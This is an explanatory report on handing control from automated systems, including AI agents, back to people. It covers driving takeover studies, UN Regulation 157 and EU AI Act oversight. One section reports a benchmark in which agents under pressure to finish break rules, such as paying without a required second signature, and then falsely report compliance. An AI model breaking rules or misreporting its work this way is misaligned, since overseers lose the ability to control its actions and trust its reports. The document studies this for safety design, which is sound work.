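*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes two definitions of takeover time. The first is the time until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. The second is the time until the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Drivers take about as long to get physically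 ready in hard situations as in easy ones, perhaps because the response is partly a reflex, so the first measure is a poor indication of whether they are ready to drive.

People can make a deliberate input before they understand the situation. The pilot of Air France 447 pulled the nose up soon after the autopilot disconnected, without having identified the fault. In driving studies, the best evidence of how much extra time people need to understand the situation is the warning time researchers recommend. Liang and colleagues found recommendations of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers made their first deliberate input after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning left them another 6 seconds.

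Even these recommended warnings may be too short. In eight of the 11 experiments that the review tabulates, the researchers recommended the longest warning they had tested or an even longer one, so they had not found the point at which more time stops helping. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given the commonly used seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation. A fast response to a short warning does not show that the warning was long enough, because drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.1 seconds when given 3 seconds, and after 3.5 seconds when given 11.

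When a person takes over from an AI agent, almost all of the delay comes from working out what the agent has done. A purchasing manager can press "take over" within a second of seeing an alarm. But if the stock-ordering agent has 40 open orders and each takes two minutes to check against the supplier's records, the manager needs 80 minutes to learn what the agent has committed the company to. The driving figures don't apply to this kind of job, but the gap between gaining control and being able to use it must be wider.

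### Lost skill and ignored alarms

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person who takes over from an automated system may be badly prepared to do so. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who mostly monitors the system. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who was once skilled may no longer be after years of monitoring a plant. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

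Bainbridge also argued that operators who control a process by hand know what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next, while someone who has only been monitoring has to work this out before taking over. Bainbridge noted that operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Automation can also conceal a slow decline. A controller that compensates for a developing fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, so the operator takes over when the problem is already large. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully. AI agents tend not to fail obviously, because their output still looks normal as they degrade.

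Her argument rests mainly on observations of industrial plants, not on a controlled comparison of operators with and without automation. The driving studies, in which people took over faster the second time, support it only loosely because they show the effect of a few minutes of practice rather than years without practice. Still, her remedy of letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift is easy to copy. A purchasing manager could place a few orders personally each week, which would also give a few results to compare with the agent's.

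False alarms add to the delay or prevent a response. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a main task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. If people did the same with a monitor that catches 90% of failures but whose alarms are true only 15% of the time, they would respond to about 14% of the failures.

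Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions given to US air traffic controllers, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They could see the aircraft on their own screens and had often acted before the warning came. People who can check the situation independently can tolerate many more false alarms than people who see only the alarm.

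An alarm can also look false because it comes early. Liang and colleagues cite a warning by Huang and Pitts that drivers may dismiss a request to take over if they see no reason for it yet. This is a problem when monitoring a slow decline, because the most useful alarm comes while the agent still appears to be working well. The alarm should include the evidence for it, such as the results of the last ten canary tests beside those of the original ten.

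### UN Regulation 157

The most detailed public set of handback triggers applies to cars that keep to their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows such systems at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021 with an original limit of 60 km/h. The table gives the main situations in which the car must ask the driver to take over:

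| Situation | When the car must ask |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detection |
| Failure that affects the system's ability to meet the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| Data recorder not working, or self-check no longer passed | Immediately |
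| Driver out of the seat | After more than one second |
| Driver's seat belt unbuckled | Immediately |
| Driver apparently unavailable | After at most 15 seconds of warning |
| Driver brakes, accelerates or uses the indicator | As soon as the input is strong enough to seem intentional |

Three of these triggers concern the driver's readiness to take over. The car must keep checking for signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, and treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have appeared in the last 30 seconds. It checks even when everything is working, so that it can detect a sleeping driver before the driver has to take over. Few operators of AI agents have an equivalent, though a harness could easily check whether the agent's named supervisor has answered any message that day.

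A request for the driver to take over begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The car switches off films and other entertainment on its screens but keeps driving. Within four seconds, it must strengthen the warning and add a vibration or similar physical signal. If the driver still hasn't responded ten seconds after the request, the car may begin to stop itself. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. It normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s², switches on the hazard lights and, if it can change lanes, looks for a safer place to stop than its own lane. The driver can't reactivate the system until the engine is restarted.

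At 130 km/h, or about 36 metres per second, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds of warning. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. For a planned event at that speed, the request therefore has to come about 19 seconds, or 520 metres, ahead, unless the car slows down during the warning. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have taken control more than six seconds after the car stopped.

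At this speed, the regulation requires the car's sensors to cover only 150 metres ahead, which the car travels in about four seconds. That is too little time to hand control to the driver when the car detects a stationary obstacle, so the car has to brake or steer round it by itself. The regulation relies on the car to handle anything that first appears within sensor range, and handback works only for hazards identified well in advance.

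Regulation 157 also deals with gradual decline. Manufacturers must show that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' range below the required minimum during the system's lifetime, and the car must continuously check for sensor failures and measure how far it can see. The car must adapt its top speed to its current range, so if the range shrinks, it can lower that speed without immediately handing control back. A maximum speed of 130 km/h requires a range of 150 metres, while 100 km/h requires only 90. Few AI agents have such a graded limit, although a harness could lower an agent's spending limit as its canary results fall.

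When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car must also confirm that the driver is paying attention before handing over control, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A camera can measure attention, but an attentive driver may still not understand the situation.

Finally, the car records the time of every request and the reason for it. A manufacturer could use these records to count how often each trigger led to an unnecessary handback, which cannot be determined from incident investigations.

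### The newest rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for systems that handle the entire driving task, including in vehicles without driver controls. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show the system drives at least as well as a competent person. They must also run an audited safety management system, monitor performance continuously once vehicles are on the road, and report the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on this evidence than on fixed pass/fail tests.

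Monitoring in service is important for detecting gradual decline, because a test at approval cannot show how a sensor will perform after four years. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment that also specifies recording camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These recordings would help explain a failed handover, but they are far too short to show a slow decline before it.

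UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, will take longer. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and countries then have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that let cars do more while still only assisting the driver. ETSC, a European road safety group, calls the technology these rules allow "risky" in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Bainbridge's argument gives a reason for concern, since the driver remains responsible while having less and less to do.

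### How often AI agents pause, and whether they should

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how control returns to users during ordinary use of Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. New users let it carry out every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently stopped checking each step and begun watching for problems.

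This suits programming, where a user can often see a mistake on the screen and undo it. It would be riskier for an agent that runs for three weeks with nobody there to interrupt it. The study's counts also do not show whether the agent paused at the right moments. Many of its questions offered the user a choice between approaches, which is useful but does not show that the agent had detected its own failure.

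Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the timing more directly in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They removed details from programming tasks and let agents ask a simulated user for them. The answers raised performance by up to 74% over agents that could not ask. But the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they were poor at deciding when to ask.

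An external rule can make that decision instead. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues had a language model list several next actions and assign each a probability. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, both may seem plausible. The system keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold and asks a person if more than one remains. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration, so that the kept actions include a correct one in a chosen share of cases. As with robot failure detectors, that guarantee holds only while new situations resemble those used for calibration. An agent that has become confidently wrong would keep only one action, the wrong one, and would not ask for help.

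### Agents under pressure to finish

Operators who want uninterrupted work often instruct an agent to keep going until the task is done, and some harnesses send it back to work whenever it stops. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects an agent that ought to stop. It used 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations, each with a task that the agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In one, a payment needed two signatures and had one. The people who could give approval were away and the agent could not ask them, so the only acceptable outcome was to do part of the work, stop and report.

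The researchers ran 12 open models with and without pressure. The pressure consisted of the harness's standard instructions to complete the task, a sentence telling the agent not to leave it unfinished, and up to six reminders to continue. Each reminder stated that it did not come from the user. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule:

| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
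|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Violation rates varied widely between models. When the agent was under pressure and the rule was in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. In 98.3% of violations, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool, so agents rarely broke the rule because they hadn't seen it. In a sample of violations that an AI judge examined, the agent had usually written the rule down itself.

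In a task based on the missing signature, Gemma 4 12B correctly stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for approval. A second reminder from the harness then led it to break the rule by paying through an option reserved for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the model did not pay after any of the six reminders.

Removing the reminders would not solve the whole problem, because half of the additional violations came before any reminder, when the agent had received only the initial instructions to finish. A reminder that contained only the notice about its origin, with no instruction to continue, made almost no difference, so the interruption itself was not the cause.

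The agents' final reports were unreliable as well. In 60 of the 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, the agent falsely reported that it had complied, and in 67 it disclosed the violation. In most of the rest, it described what it had done without mentioning that this broke a rule. A person who reads only the report would miss most of the violations, so the harness should base its account of what happened on the tools' records.

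Lee and colleagues used one harness and no proprietary models, and they did not test agents that had lost competence. Their scenarios left the agent nobody to ask, so the results don't show what it would have done with a manager available. But operators can take two simple precautions from the results. They can put the rules that matter in the instruction itself, and they can tell the agent there that stopping with a report is an acceptable way to end the task.

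### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

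Article 14 covers both detecting a decline and responding to it, but it sets no numerical limits, such as how long the person should have to respond or how many false alarms are too many. An operator could formally comply by providing a stop button without having anyone watch the agent closely enough to know when to press it, although the word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object.

The requirement applies only to high-risk uses, which include hiring and managing staff, assessing credit, and safety functions in critical infrastructure. It usually wouldn't cover an agent that only orders parts, but it would probably cover one that recommends dismissing an employee, as the shop manager Luna did in San Francisco, if the shop were in the EU. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that already had their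 own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Four responses to an alarm

Handing over the whole job is only one of the things an operator can do when an alarm sounds. The harness can also notify someone and let the agent continue, require approval for risky actions, or bring the agent to a safe stop. These responses need very different lead times:

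| Response | Lead time needed before the harm | What the person must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Time until someone reads the message, understands it and acts | What has changed, the evidence, and how soon it could matter |
| Ask approval for risky actions | One step, because the agent waits | The exact action, its cost, whether it can be undone, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Safe stop | Time to reach a safe state | Where the agent stopped, what remains open, and how long it can stay that way |
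| Full handback | Time to notice, rebuild the whole picture and take control | The goal, the standing rules, all open commitments, the suspected fault, and when someone last verified the work |

Notifying someone is the least disruptive response, but the alarm has to come early because the agent keeps working in the meantime. If a manager reads messages every four hours and the agent places an order every hour, it will place an average of two more orders before anyone sees the alarm. That is acceptable if the company can cancel the orders, or if the decline will take weeks to matter.

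When an agent must ask for approval, it cannot take the risky action until someone answers, so a slow answer causes delay but no other harm. The hard part is choosing which actions should require approval. Suppose the agent places 60 orders a day, of which 57 are below $200 and three are above $5,000. Requiring approval for only those three interrupts the manager three times and covers more than half the spending. If all 60 required approval, the manager would soon start approving them without reading. The request should show the price and quantity from the order system, because the agent's own description may be wrong. Approval does not catch omissions, because an agent that forgets to reorder a part makes no request for the manager to review.

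A safe stop needs only enough time for the machine to reach a safe state. A car braking from 130 km/h needs nine seconds, and an AI agent needs perhaps one tool call, provided the harness can enforce the stop without relying on the model. The expected-cost rule for handbacks also applies to safe stops, with the agent's idle time counted in place of a person's time.

Full handback needs the longest lead time and the most information, and it relies most on the skill that Bainbridge expected to fade. A purchasing manager would get as little help from a log of several thousand steps as the pilots of flight 447 got from the cockpit messages. A better handover would start with a list of open orders taken from the suppliers' records, followed by the rules still in force and the date someone last checked the work.

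Regulation 157 requires the car to ask the driver to take over before stopping, because a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous. Most software agents can stop first and then ask a person to take over. If the stock-ordering agent stops placing orders as soon as the alarm sounds, the next purchase is delayed, but the agent can't make another bad one during the 80 minutes that the manager needs to check 40 open orders. Stopping the agent does not stop orders already on their way, so the manager should start with those that the company can still cancel.
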